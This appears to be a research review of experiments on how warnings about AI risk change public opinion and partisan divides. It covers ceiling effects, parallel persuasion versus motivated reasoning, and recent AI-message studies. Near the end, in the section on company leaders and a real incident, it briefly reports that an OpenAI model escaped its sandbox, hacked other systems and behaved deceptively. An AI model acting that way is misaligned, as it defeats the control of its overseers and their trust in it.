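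In practice the danger is smaller. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, found experimentally that most people treat the steps on a scale as roughly equal. They also reanalysed more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers, most of them about wellbeing. Under plausible changes in the spacing of answers, the direction of an effect usually stayed the same, but the relative size of two effects often changed. It is therefore safer to claim that a warning raised concern than to claim that it raised concern twice as much in one group as in another.

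### Remedies and their costs

A scale with more points doesn't necessarily give people who are already worried more room to report an increase. Hoes and Gilardi measured belief that AI could cause existential harm on both a five-point and a ten-point scale. Headlines about existential risk raised answers by 0.25 points on the five-point scale and 0.31 points on the ten-point scale, or about 6% and 3% of each scale's length. Only the five-point result stayed significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. Ashkinaze and colleagues used sliders from 0 to 100 in their satellite experiment to reduce ceiling effects, but a quarter of the people who wrote about a satellite attack still rated the issue's personal importance at the maximum.

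More extreme labels may give worried people more room to show an increase in concern than extra points on the scale would. The scale in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) runs from AI being "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", and even quite worried people may hesitate to choose "always". But this kind of scale combines hope and fear, so a change in either could shift the answer. A question such as how many times worse than a pandemic an AI catastrophe would be has no upper limit, but a few enormous answers can dominate the average.

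Probability estimates leave most people room to raise their answer, and they have a clearer meaning than "very concerned". However, they measure belief rather than worry. Converting them to log-odds means that equally strong evidence should produce the same shift wherever people start. This doesn't work for answers of 0% or 100%, whose log-odds are infinite.

People who already say they are worried about AI could still move it a long way up when asked to rank it against other problems, a change that a concern scale can miss. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites various polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet in the paper's own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, the public ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. Rankings are relative, however, so if a message makes someone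 more worried about both AI and war, the ranking may not change.

Two people who both choose "extremely concerned" may differ in whether they would give money or an afternoon to the cause. Hoes and Gilardi included signing a petition among their outcomes, but that takes little effort. More demanding actions distinguish better among very worried people, but few people take them, so an experiment needs a large sample. Whether people act also depends on their free time, their income and whether they think acting will do any good.

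A Tobit model treats a top answer of 5 as "5 or more" and uses the spread of the lower answers to estimate how far above 5 people probably are. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, simulated data in which a predictor and an outcome shared a ceiling, as worry before and after a message might. In 52% to 70% of the simulations with 100 people and 10% of them at the ceiling on the predictor, ordinary regression found an interaction that did not exist. The Tobit models did so in about 5% or 6%, close to the intended rate. The false positive rate would be different in an experiment with a randomly assigned message, but the simulations show that even a modest ceiling can seriously distort results.

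The correction assumes that true concern follows a bell curve, even above the ceiling, where nobody can observe it. The more people give the top answer, the more the estimate depends on that assumption. If everyone in the worried group answers 5 after the message, their answers provide almost no information for estimating their true concern. Wang and Li also applied their models to memory tests of 96 young adults, and one version failed to produce an estimate of the interaction.

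Ordinal models use only the order of the answers and estimate the cutoffs between them. *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence* (2026) argues that averages and differences are generally inappropriate for such data, and derives bounds on other measures of an effect. These methods don't assume that the steps between answers are equal, but a range of possible effects is harder to explain to a campaign or a government agency than a gain of 0.3 points.

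Reporting how many people in each group gave each answer, before and after, takes only extra space. It can't capture concern that grows beyond the top of the scale, but it shows how many people had already chosen the top answer and couldn't move higher. In the Harvard figures, for instance, agreement of any kind rose by only 3 points while strong agreement rose by 12, so most of the visible change came from people who already agreed.

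### The floor under the unconcerned

Unconcerned people have the same problem at the other end of the scale. In the Quinnipiac poll, 11% of Americans were "not concerned at all". That is below the 15% rule of thumb when applied to the whole sample, but these people make up 44% of the unconcerned. They could not give a lower answer after a message that annoyed them. If 70% of a group start at 1, where 1 is the lowest answer, and 30% start at 2, a message that lowers everyone's underlying concern by one point lowers the measured average by only 0.3, so the floor hides most of the backfire.

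A coarse answer scale can also hide early changes of mind. Someone who considered AI extinction absurd may come to see it as merely far-fetched, and still answer "not concerned at all". Probability ranges can hide changes too. The lowest range at Harvard covered everything under 5%, so a person who moved from 0.1% to 4% would have given the same answer twice, even though their estimate had risen fortyfold. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was 5%, which suggests that many experts would choose this range. Letting people type their own number would help, if they can distinguish one small probability from another.

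If many people start at the ends of a survey's scale, the survey will record little of the change when a message makes the worried more worried and the dismissive even less worried. Finding that the two groups moved equally or converged is then weak evidence against polarization. If the measured gap widens anyway, the true gap has probably widened by more.

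## Parallel persuasion and partisan motivated reasoning as rival accounts

If a warning about AI persuades some people and not others, even on a scale that leaves everyone room to move, researchers still have to explain why. Political scientists have two main theories of how people respond to arguments against their own side. According to parallel persuasion, opposing groups move in the same direction by similar amounts, so the gap between them stays about the same. According to motivated reasoning, people judge evidence partly by whether they like its conclusion, so the same message can drive groups apart. Researchers developed both theories on issues such as gun control and the death penalty, and the evidence below comes from studies of similar issues, not warnings about AI.

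### Small moves in the same direction

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) argues that facts and arguments designed to push an attitude one way move nearly everyone a little in that direction. The typical effect of an op-ed, a video advertisement or a summary of a scientific finding is about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. Ten days later, a third to a half of the effect remains. The theory doesn't cover group cues, which are messages about who supports a policy, because these can push members of different parties in opposite directions.

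In one of his experiments, run with Emily Ekins and David Kirby, the treatment group read an op-ed by Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax, and the control group read nothing. Among 860 people recruited from an online labour market, the op-ed raised support on a seven-point scale by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Among 518 policy professionals, the increases were 0.52 and 0.29 points, respectively. All four groups moved toward Paul's position, including Democrats who worked in or around politics.

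In the online sample, though, Republicans moved twice as far as Democrats, a statistically significant difference. Republicans already liked the flat tax more, so the op-ed widened a gap of just over one point by about 0.6. Coppock still counts this as parallel because the effects have the same sign and are broadly similar in size. Someone who cared mainly about the gap would call it polarizing. The op-ed described its author as a Republican, and this group cue may explain some of the difference.

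Coppock separates a strong form of the theory, in which information has exactly the same effect on everyone, from a weak form, in which no group moves away from the message. He calls the strong form trivially easy to disprove. The weak form has much better support, and it conflicts with the more pessimistic versions of motivated reasoning.

*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) divided people mainly by their prior view of a policy instead of by party. In one experiment, 1,170 people watched two short videos about the minimum wage. The table shows how the videos changed support for raising it, on a seven-point scale, compared with people who saw one video from each side.

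| View before the videos | Two videos in favour | Two videos against |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | +0.77 | −0.13 |
| Moderates | +0.55 | −0.66 |
| Supporters | +0.35 | −0.48 |

Opponents of a higher minimum wage moved the most after watching videos in favour of it, which we wouldn't expect if people mainly defended their existing views. But supporters already averaged more than 6 out of 7, so they had little room to move up. The researchers also asked people to name the right minimum wage in dollars, which left more room. Two videos in favour raised supporters' answers by $1.40 and opponents' by $0.60, while two videos against lowered them by $1.70 and $0.70. Supporters moved further whichever way the videos argued, which a wish to defend their own view can't explain.

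A second experiment, on a national sample of 2,122 people, took place days after the mass shooting in Orlando in June 2016. Evidence against gun control cut support for stricter laws by 8 points among supporters and by a statistically insignificant 2 points among opponents. Evidence for or against gun control had little effect on people's views of specific gun policies, perhaps because the national debate over guns was then at its height.

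### How people pick apart an unwelcome argument

Ziva Kunda's 1990 essay *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* is the usual starting point for the rival theory. An earlier draft of Coppock's book, *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2019), discusses it at length. Motivated reasoning theorists distinguish an accuracy goal, to reach the correct conclusion, from a directional goal, to reach a particular one. Kunda claims that people with a directional goal still reason in ordinary ways, but that the goal influences which memories and rules of thumb they use.

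Suppose someone who thinks AI risk is hype opens an article about losing control of advanced AI. The headline annoys them before they have considered the argument. Because they dislike the article's conclusion, they read slowly and look for a weak step, whereas they would have skimmed an article calling the fears overblown. They think of objections, such as earlier predictions about technology that failed, and with these fresh in mind, they judge the article to be poor. If the objections seem stronger than the article, they may end up more confident in their view than when they started.

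Charles Taber and Milton Lodge tested these steps on undergraduates in 2006. Students rated arguments on their own side of the gun control debate as stronger, and they took longer to read opposing arguments and wrote more criticisms of them. When students could choose what to read, they tended to pick sources that agreed with them. Coppock accepts all of these findings.

He disputes the last step, in which scrutiny makes people more extreme. Taber and Lodge compared the students' attitudes before and after reading, with no control group, and the students chose what to read. Gun control supporters mostly read arguments for gun control, so both sides could have moved toward what they read and still ended up further apart. A later experiment by Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson randomly varied how much unwelcome information people saw. Small amounts had no clear effect, and larger amounts moved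 people toward the information.

The classic demonstration of polarization has similar problems. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed students who supported or opposed the death penalty the same mixed evidence about whether it deters crime. Supporters reported becoming more supportive and opponents more opposed. But the study had no comparison group that saw different evidence, and it relied on students' own reports of how they had changed.

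Guess and Coppock reran the study on about 680 people, each of whom read two research reports. They randomly varied whether the reports found that the death penalty reduces crime, increases it or has no clear effect. Reading two reports in favour of deterrence, rather than two against it, raised belief in deterrence by about one point out of seven among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Support for the death penalty rose by 0.68 points among supporters but only 0.22 among opponents. The two groups drew the same factual lesson but gave it different weight when judging the policy. Similarly, a warning could convince two groups equally that AI is dangerous, but lead only one of them to conclude that the government should step in.

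Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information, and 11 were statistically significant. Because these are group averages, some individuals could still have moved the other way. The published article contained eight mistakes, listed in *Errata*, none of which changes its conclusions.

### Where the predictions differ

| | Parallel persuasion | Motivated reasoning |
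|---|---|---|
| Direction of movement | Both groups move toward the message | People who dislike the message move less, stay put or move away |
| Gap between groups | About the same as before | Wider |
| Rated quality of the message | Lower among people who disagree, with little effect on how far they move | Lower among people who disagree, and this blocks or reverses persuasion |

Under both theories, people can rate unwelcome messages as weak, so low ratings are not evidence that a message failed to persuade. Researchers and journalists often write that people "reject" an argument when the study measured only how much people liked it.

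Someone can call a message weak and still move toward its position, because a weak argument is some evidence. In the odds formula, a reader who rates a message poorly gives it a likelihood ratio closer to 1, but not below it. If a reader puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20%, a warning they find convincing, with a ratio of 3, would move them to 43%. One they find weak, with a ratio of 1.3, would still move them to about 25%. They would move away only if they thought the warning was more likely to appear if AI were safe than if it were dangerous, which is an odd thing to believe about most warnings.

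Coppock works through the extreme case of climate sceptics who think that only 5% of studies are good, and that a good study would find climate change to be real 1% of the time and a bad one 95% of the time. Under Bayes' rule, they should give a study that finds climate change real about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being good, and a study that calls it a hoax a 51% chance. These judgments follow from their prior beliefs without any wish to reach a particular conclusion, even though they look like blatant bias. In a separate calculation, sceptics think a report of warming is almost as likely if climate change isn't real (98%) as if it is (99%). The report still raises their belief that climate change is real, from 1% to 1.01%.

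Coppock also separates persuasion from feelings about the messenger: "Making someone angry doesn't mean you didn't persuade them." He imagines a progressive whose uncle argues for a border wall over Thanksgiving dinner. The progressive's liking for the uncle falls from 90 to 8 out of 100, but their support for other kinds of border security rises from 20 to 25.

### When trust and motive look the same

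Suppose a scientist's warning moves Democrats more than Republicans. Republicans may have resisted it to protect their political identity, or they may have updated honestly but started from a different estimate of the risk or trusted scientists less. The experiment would give the same result in each case, which statisticians call an identification problem. In a 2019 review on climate change, James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued that most of the evidence for directional reasoning fits equally well with people trying to be accurate but disagreeing about which evidence is credible.

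If distrust is the obstacle, a messenger whom Republicans trust should be able to persuade them with the same argument. If people are instead protecting an identity, a new messenger may help only as long as the conclusion doesn't threaten that identity. The two causes can also overlap, since someone may have come to distrust scientists because they disliked what scientists kept finding.

We can't use Bayes' rule to choose between the two accounts, because it places no limits on what people believe beforehand or how they interpret evidence. Coppock shows that, depending on those two things, a perfectly consistent Bayesian can change their view by almost any amount in either direction. He therefore doesn't claim that parallel movement proves people are rational.

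Parallel movement may even be a sign of bias. People who start far apart, see the same evidence and agree on what it means should converge over time. The political scientist Larry Bartels argued in 2002 that partisans who move in parallel and never converge are therefore biased. John Bullock replied in 2009 that this holds only if the truth is fixed, and the merits of a political party can change from year to year. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of Coppock's book, Andrew Little suggests that motivated reasoning may explain the lack of convergence. In his own mathematical models, motivated reasoning usually weakens the effect of information and seldom reverses it. Druckman adds that Coppock's experiments neither measured nor manipulated people's motives, so they can't rule out directional reasoning.

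The obvious remedy is to manipulate motives directly. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises several experiments that tried this. In one, Bolsen and colleagues (2014) described an American energy law and told some participants that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, and others that they would have to justify their opinion of the law. Those who expected to defend their affiliation agreed with their party more than the control group did, while those who expected to defend their opinion answered much like the control group. This may mean that the control group was already trying to be accurate, but the instruction to justify an opinion may also have been too weak to matter.

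Coppock doubts that such designs isolate a motive. Asking people to justify their party affiliation also reminds them of what their party thinks, which is information. Similarly, paying people for correct answers to factual questions makes them more accurate, but this may be because they try harder.

Another approach is to measure how people interpret evidence before they see it. Researchers in linguistics asked one group for its prior beliefs, a second how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis, and a third for its conclusions. The first two groups' answers predicted the third's very well. An experimenter could similarly ask people how likely an AI researcher would be to warn of catastrophe if the danger were real, and how likely if it were not, and then calculate how much a warning should change their beliefs. If people changed their beliefs less than their own answers implied,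 but only when the warning was unwelcome, motivated reasoning would be the better explanation. But motivated reasoning might also bias the likelihoods they gave, especially if they guessed that a warning would follow.

### Unwelcome messages from a chatbot

Recent experiments use AI models to write persuasive messages, so researchers can argue against each person's own view. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two such experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on the place of teachers' political views in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against whatever position the participant held, without saying which groups supported the other side. Participants either read a message, which was generic or tailored to them, or had a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly or asked questions to draw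 out their own reasons for changing their minds.

Attitudes moved toward the opposing position by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups, except that the questioning approach had no significant effect on immigration. Neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly more effective than a single generic message. These results fit Coppock's typical effect and are hard to reconcile with the idea that unwelcome arguments usually entrench people's views. But nobody received a message they already agreed with, so the experiments can't test the milder version of motivated reasoning, which predicts that a welcome message would have moved people further.

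Participants moved toward the other side's position, but in most conditions they came no closer to seeing their opponents as reasonable or worthy of respect. The exceptions were the two conversational approaches on the topic of schools, and in many of those conversations the model had itself argued for tolerance.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, changed what people believed about the source, ChatGPT. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and discussed one such view with ChatGPT over three rounds. Beforehand, some read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing party. Others read the same warning and facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,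 and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning it fell by 0.86, a 28% reduction in persuasion (with a margin from 16% to 40%). So a chatbot that people believed to be on the other side still had almost three quarters of its effect. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. A general caution that AI systems can be biased, which didn't mention a party, made no detectable difference.

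Participants who had seen the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, but they weren't more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this is closest to what motivated reasoning predicts. It also fits distrust, since anyone who learns that a speaker is slanted has reason to question them more closely. If people were defending their party, the warning should have had the most effect on strong partisans, or on people whose mistaken view matched their party's position. The researchers found no significant difference in either case, or between Democrats and Republicans. This somewhat favors distrust, although the comparisons could have missed a moderate difference.

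### What happens when the parties take sides

Parallel movement is most likely to fail when people learn that the parties are polarized on an issue. Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested this in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), using oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill on the legal status of young immigrants. They varied the strength of the arguments and whether participants read that the parties were polarized. According to Pate and colleagues' summary, participants moved toward their own party's position, and rated the arguments to match, only when the parties were described as polarized. Kevin Mullinix's 2016 experiment on tax cuts and an education bill also found that party endorsements and polarization affected both support for the policies and ratings of the arguments.

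Following a party cue isn't necessarily irrational. Someone who shares a party's values and has no time to study a bill learns something useful from the party's position. The identification problem therefore applies here too, but for anyone trying to inform the public, the effect is much the same either way, because the two sides no longer respond alike once they receive the cue.

How much this limits Coppock's theory depends on how often people hear arguments without cues. In the 2023 discussion, Eunji Kim says that most persuasive messages in today's media contain cues, and John Sides doubts that survey experiments tell us much about public opinion outside the experiments. Druckman answers that arguments still matter when cues are present. Long-term trends support both sides. Between 2001 and 2017, support for same-sex marriage rose in all 19 demographic groups that Pew tracked, by 30 points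 among Democrats and 19 among Republicans. On abortion, the parties held nearly identical views in the 1970s and 1980s and have since moved in opposite directions. Neither trend comes from an experiment, so the parties' supporters may have heard different messages, and some people may have changed party to fit their views on abortion.

An article that explains how people might lose control of advanced AI resembles the messages in Coppock's experiments, so it would probably move Republicans and Democrats in the same direction. A news story that contrasted President Trump's opposition to a slowdown with Democrats' support for one would look more like the polarized condition in the 2013 study. Some of the damage from politicization may be avoidable. In a 2015 study by Bolsen and Druckman, politicized claims lowered support for fracking and carbon nanotubes. Warning people about politicization,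 correcting the claims or asking people to be accurate each raised support again.

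## What AI experiments show about Republicans and Democrats

Five research teams have tested messages about AI on large samples that included Americans. Only one reports whether the effect depended on political ideology, and it found no significant difference. The main reports of the other four give only average effects. Claims about how Republicans and Democrats respond to warnings about AI therefore rest mostly on studies of other issues, polls that tested no message, or a few focus groups.

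### Averages from politically mixed samples

Of the five teams, Hoes and Gilardi came closest to testing warnings about existential risk. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read the headlines and opening lines of five articles about AI as a threat to humanity. A control group read none. The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third.

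Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that all of them would have the same ideological tone, and they balanced their samples by ideology. Balancing keeps the average from leaning toward one side, but it doesn't show whether liberals and conservatives responded alike. The article doesn't report separate effects for the two groups. Other researchers could estimate them from the publicly archived data if the files record each person's ideology.

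A longer message produced larger changes. In a May 2024 experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, 877 Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI, including surveillance and students who no longer learn to write. Another 829 read a matching article on the benefits, and a control group of 1,330 saw only a one-sentence definition of AI. Participants rated AI's future impact on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive). The risk article lowered the average rating by 0.80 points, and the benefits article raised it by 0.40. Relative to the length of the scale, the risk article's effect was about twice that of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, although the questions were different.

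The risk article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, whereas the benefits article didn't reduce it. The text reports identical effects on two other outcomes, the belief that AI's benefits outweigh its risks and support for developing AI further. For both, the effect is −0.67 for the risk article and 0.24 for the benefits article. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence, so it would be unwise to rely on either pair of figures without checking the full regression tables.

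The main text of this article reports no effects by party either. The researchers recommend that future studies look at demographic differences and at how people respond to messages from sources they trust or distrust, such as a political party. One complication in splitting the existing data by party is that the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that couldn't apply to the control group. If impatient readers were more common in one party, that party's remaining readers would differ from its control group in patience as well as in what they had read.

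### A politician without a party

The exception is *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the weeks before the American election of November 2024. Participants first placed themselves on a left-right scale and wrote a short opinion on how AI and automation were affecting jobs. A language model classified the opinions as optimistic, pessimistic, balanced or "don't know".

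Most participants then read a short speech by an invented politician, while a control group read nothing. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and promised to promote the technology. A balanced speech combined the two.

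The pessimistic speech raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the share who mentioned job losses as a concern by 12.1 points. In the American sample alone, the increases were 6.3 and 11.5 points. The optimistic speech lowered these shares by 2.6 and 2.9 points across the three countries. The effects of the speeches did not differ significantly between people of different ideologies, or between people who knew little about AI and those who knew more.

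Prior belief did matter. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among people who had started out pessimistic, and the pessimistic speech raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had started out optimistic. As a result, the two groups moved closer together. Some of this may be a ceiling effect, because pessimists were already more likely to mention job losses, which left fewer of them to persuade. But a ceiling effect can't explain why the optimistic speech reduced pessimists' demand for intervention.

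Battiston and colleagues conclude that messages about AI reduce polarization between optimists and pessimists about technology, which they measured by asking which of three petitions people would sign. Among those willing to sign one, readers of the optimistic and balanced speeches were more likely to choose the balanced petition over the two more extreme ones. This doesn't show that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together, since each party contains both optimists and pessimists.

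The finding on ideology is also less precise than the size of the study suggests. About 1,760 of the American participants intended to vote Democratic and 1,490 Republican, divided among four groups. By a rough calculation, the difference between the parties' responses would have had to reach about nine points to be statistically significant. If the pessimistic speech had raised demand for intervention by ten points among Democrats and three among Republicans, a test on the American sample would probably not have detected the difference. Pooling the three countries adds precision, but it combines the Italian left with the American left, which are different groups of people.

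The speech also carried no party label. When Battiston and colleagues asked whether the survey had a political slant, 84% of participants said no, and the rest were equally divided between those who saw a left slant and those who saw a right one. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to a political argument about AI before they know which party supports it. The experiment didn't mention human extinction, and people who respond alike to a warning about wages might still respond differently to one about losing control of AI.

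A warning can also change what people want from the government without making them more willing to act. The pessimistic speech had no clear effect on willingness to sign a petition, and the other two speeches lowered it by 3 to 3.5 points. People over 65 were an exception, as the pessimistic speech raised their willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points. But Battiston and colleagues looked at a dozen subgroups, so one or two striking results could easily be due to chance.

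None of the effects on policy preferences seems to have lasted. About two months later, 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey. Those who had read a speech were no more or less likely to want intervention than those who hadn't. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the presidency and the German government had collapsed.

### Energy use and biased data

Two more teams tested messages about narrower harms. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either a short text about AI and the environment or no text. The positive text described how AI could save energy in buildings, and the negative one compared AI's electricity demand with that of entire countries. Each text cited either a scientist or a news article.

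On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 29 points and the positive text raised it by 21. Views on policy moved much less. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies rose by 5 points after the negative text, a change on the edge of statistical significance. Republicans and Democrats might learn the same thing about electricity use but disagree about whether it calls for regulation, as supporters and opponents of the death penalty did with evidence on deterrence.

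Citing a scientist instead of a journalist made almost no difference on average. But the average difference would also be close to zero if one party responded more to scientists and the other more to journalists. Brodeur and colleagues had planned to compare people by their trust in scientists and in news media, which might have revealed such a pattern, but they left that analysis for future work. They list political ideology among the characteristics they collected, but it doesn't appear in their published list of questions or their planned subgroup analyses.

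*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), from the think tank FrameWorks Institute, describes three experiments that tested messages with much stronger political associations. The experiments involved 7,867 American adults and ran between July 2022 and March 2023. Most of the messages explained that AI reproduces the biases in its data, and many added that the harm falls mainly on "Black, Brown, and low-income communities". Some blamed corporations or the wealthy.

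Several of the messages worked on average. Describing AI as an "echo" of the interests of powerful people raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5% compared with the control group. A version that mentioned society's biases but not power raised it by only 1.8%. The researchers set quotas for party, so about 49% of each sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and about 40% were Republicans or leaned Republican. They report no effects by party, although we would most expect to find them for messages like these.

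The FrameWorks researchers also found a message that seemed to make people less worried. In interviews and focus groups, some participants feared that AI could one day take over, and hearing that AI isn't aware or conscious appeared to reassure them. The FrameWorks Institute recommends a definition of AI that says this, partly because it seemed reassuring. The main arguments about loss of control don't depend on AI being conscious, so these participants may have been reassured by a fact that doesn't bear on their fear. The researchers don't report whether the message reassured conservatives and liberals equally.

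### Divisions that no message caused

Some research that journalists cite as evidence of partisan responses to AI did not test any message. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (*Public Opinion Quarterly*, 2026), Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and two co-authors surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about how AI would affect things such as prices, product quality and jobs. They used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people who answer many questions in similar ways, and found four sets of beliefs.

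*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) summarises research in which one group expects AI to help workers and lower prices, while another expects companies to replace workers to save money. People who see AI as a threat prefer policies that delay job losses, while the optimists prefer policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining. These beliefs already follow party lines to some extent, and Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit the division.

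The survey supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. We can't tell from an existing gap in beliefs whether a message will widen it, and under parallel persuasion the gap would stay about the same. When Battiston and colleagues gave people political speeches about AI and jobs, optimists and pessimists converged, but the speeches came from an invented politician who belonged to no party. A real politician who attacked the other party over AI might well have the effect that Borwein and colleagues expect.

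The survey is also older than its publication date suggests. The interviews took place in November 2023, according to Caltech, where one of the researchers began the project. Republicans were still the more worried party in Pew's surveys that year, so the partisan division may look quite different now, even if beliefs about jobs have changed little.

Other surveys have found that the parties are not very far apart on regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports a choice experiment in which people repeatedly chose between packages of rules with randomly varied features. Left-leaning and right-leaning people differed only modestly over whether governments or companies should do the regulating. The difference was much larger between people who saw AI mainly as a risk and those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. The first group gave far more weight to safety over innovation. These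 two comparisons involve different features of the rules, so they don't prove that perceived risk matters more than ideology, but they fit Battiston and colleagues' finding that prior belief was the better predictor.

Arguments against regulation don't necessarily split the parties either. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from a research centre at the University of Maryland, reports a survey on five proposals then before Congress. Americans were receptive to the argument that regulation might harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five. Since this comparison had no control group, we can't tell how much the argument reduced support, or whether it did so more among Republicans.

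### Company leaders and a real incident

The only direct comparison of how conservatives and liberals respond to warnings of catastrophe comes from Engagious, a message-testing firm. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

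Engagious's script began with familiar problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then turned to catastrophic risks and finally to regulation. In July, the case for taking catastrophe seriously was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", an isolated testing environment, then hacked others and behaved deceptively. The firm calls this the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the new script had a sizable persuasive effect and worked with men and women of both ideologies.

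An incident could plausibly persuade people whom executives can't. Executives may have commercial reasons to make their company's product sound powerful, so a sceptical listener would think them about equally likely to give a warning whether or not the risk is real. A model breaking out of a test environment is harder to explain away, because that seems much less likely to happen if such systems are easy to control. If conservatives are more suspicious of these executives' motives than liberals are, citing an incident instead of an executive's warning would increase persuasion most among conservatives.

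Novelty could explain the improvement just as well. Participants had probably heard that technology leaders worry about AI, but the incident was news to most of them. A new argument from an executive might also have persuaded them, and the incident may become less persuasive once everyone knows about it.

Between the rounds, Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, and openly acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. The two versions of the script ran in different weeks, and participants weren't randomly assigned to them. The memo doesn't give the number of participants or any dial scores, so readers can't tell how far apart conservatives and liberals were in either round. Focus groups are usually small, and their members can influence one another. Engagious was trying to build a persuasive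 case for safety rules, and it wrote both that case and the optimistic script that participants found weak.

In the July focus groups, participants supported the six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives accepted government regulation grudgingly and preferred specific rules to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that China wouldn't restrain itself if the United States did, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently.

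If that pattern holds more widely, a warning's failure to make conservatives more worried may only slightly reduce support for particular safety rules. An experiment that measured only support for such rules could then find no party difference, even if the warning persuaded one party and not the other.

### Results from before the parties took sides

Most of the experimental evidence predates the recent changes in how Republicans and Democrats see AI companies.

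| Study | Interviews | People | Subject of the messages | Difference by party or ideology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrameWorks Institute | July 2022 to March 2023 | 7,867 | Biased AI | Not reported |
| Hoes and Gilardi | February to June 2024 | 10,800 | Existential risks, immediate risks, benefits | Not reported in the article |
| *Science Communication* experiment | May 2024 | 3,036 | Risks and benefits for daily life | Not reported in the article |
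| Battiston and colleagues | October to November 2024 | 11,418 | Jobs | None significant, by ideology |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 2025 | 2,142 | Energy and the environment | Not reported |
| Engagious (focus groups) | July to August 2026 | Not given | Catastrophic risk and regulation | Leaders' warnings weaker with conservatives |

In the 2024 Axios Harris Poll of company reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 that gap had grown to 12 points, and the gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok had also widened. Anthropic was an exception, with a gap of 1 point. Earlier that year, it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

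Democrats and Republicans have also diverged in their expectations about work. In the same poll, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) used Gallup's worker surveys to track how likely workers thought they were to lose their jobs to AI. They found no statistically clear difference between the parties through 2025, but a gap of 4.2 percentage points by the first quarter of 2026.

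Their study also shows that an apparent party difference can reflect differences in education or work. In early 2026, 30% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work. Once Bloom and Makridis accounted for education, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and when they added occupation and industry, it reversed. Similarly, an experiment might find a larger effect among Democrats only because more of them work in jobs that AI might change. The gap in fear of job loss was the only difference Bloom and Makridis couldn't explain this way.

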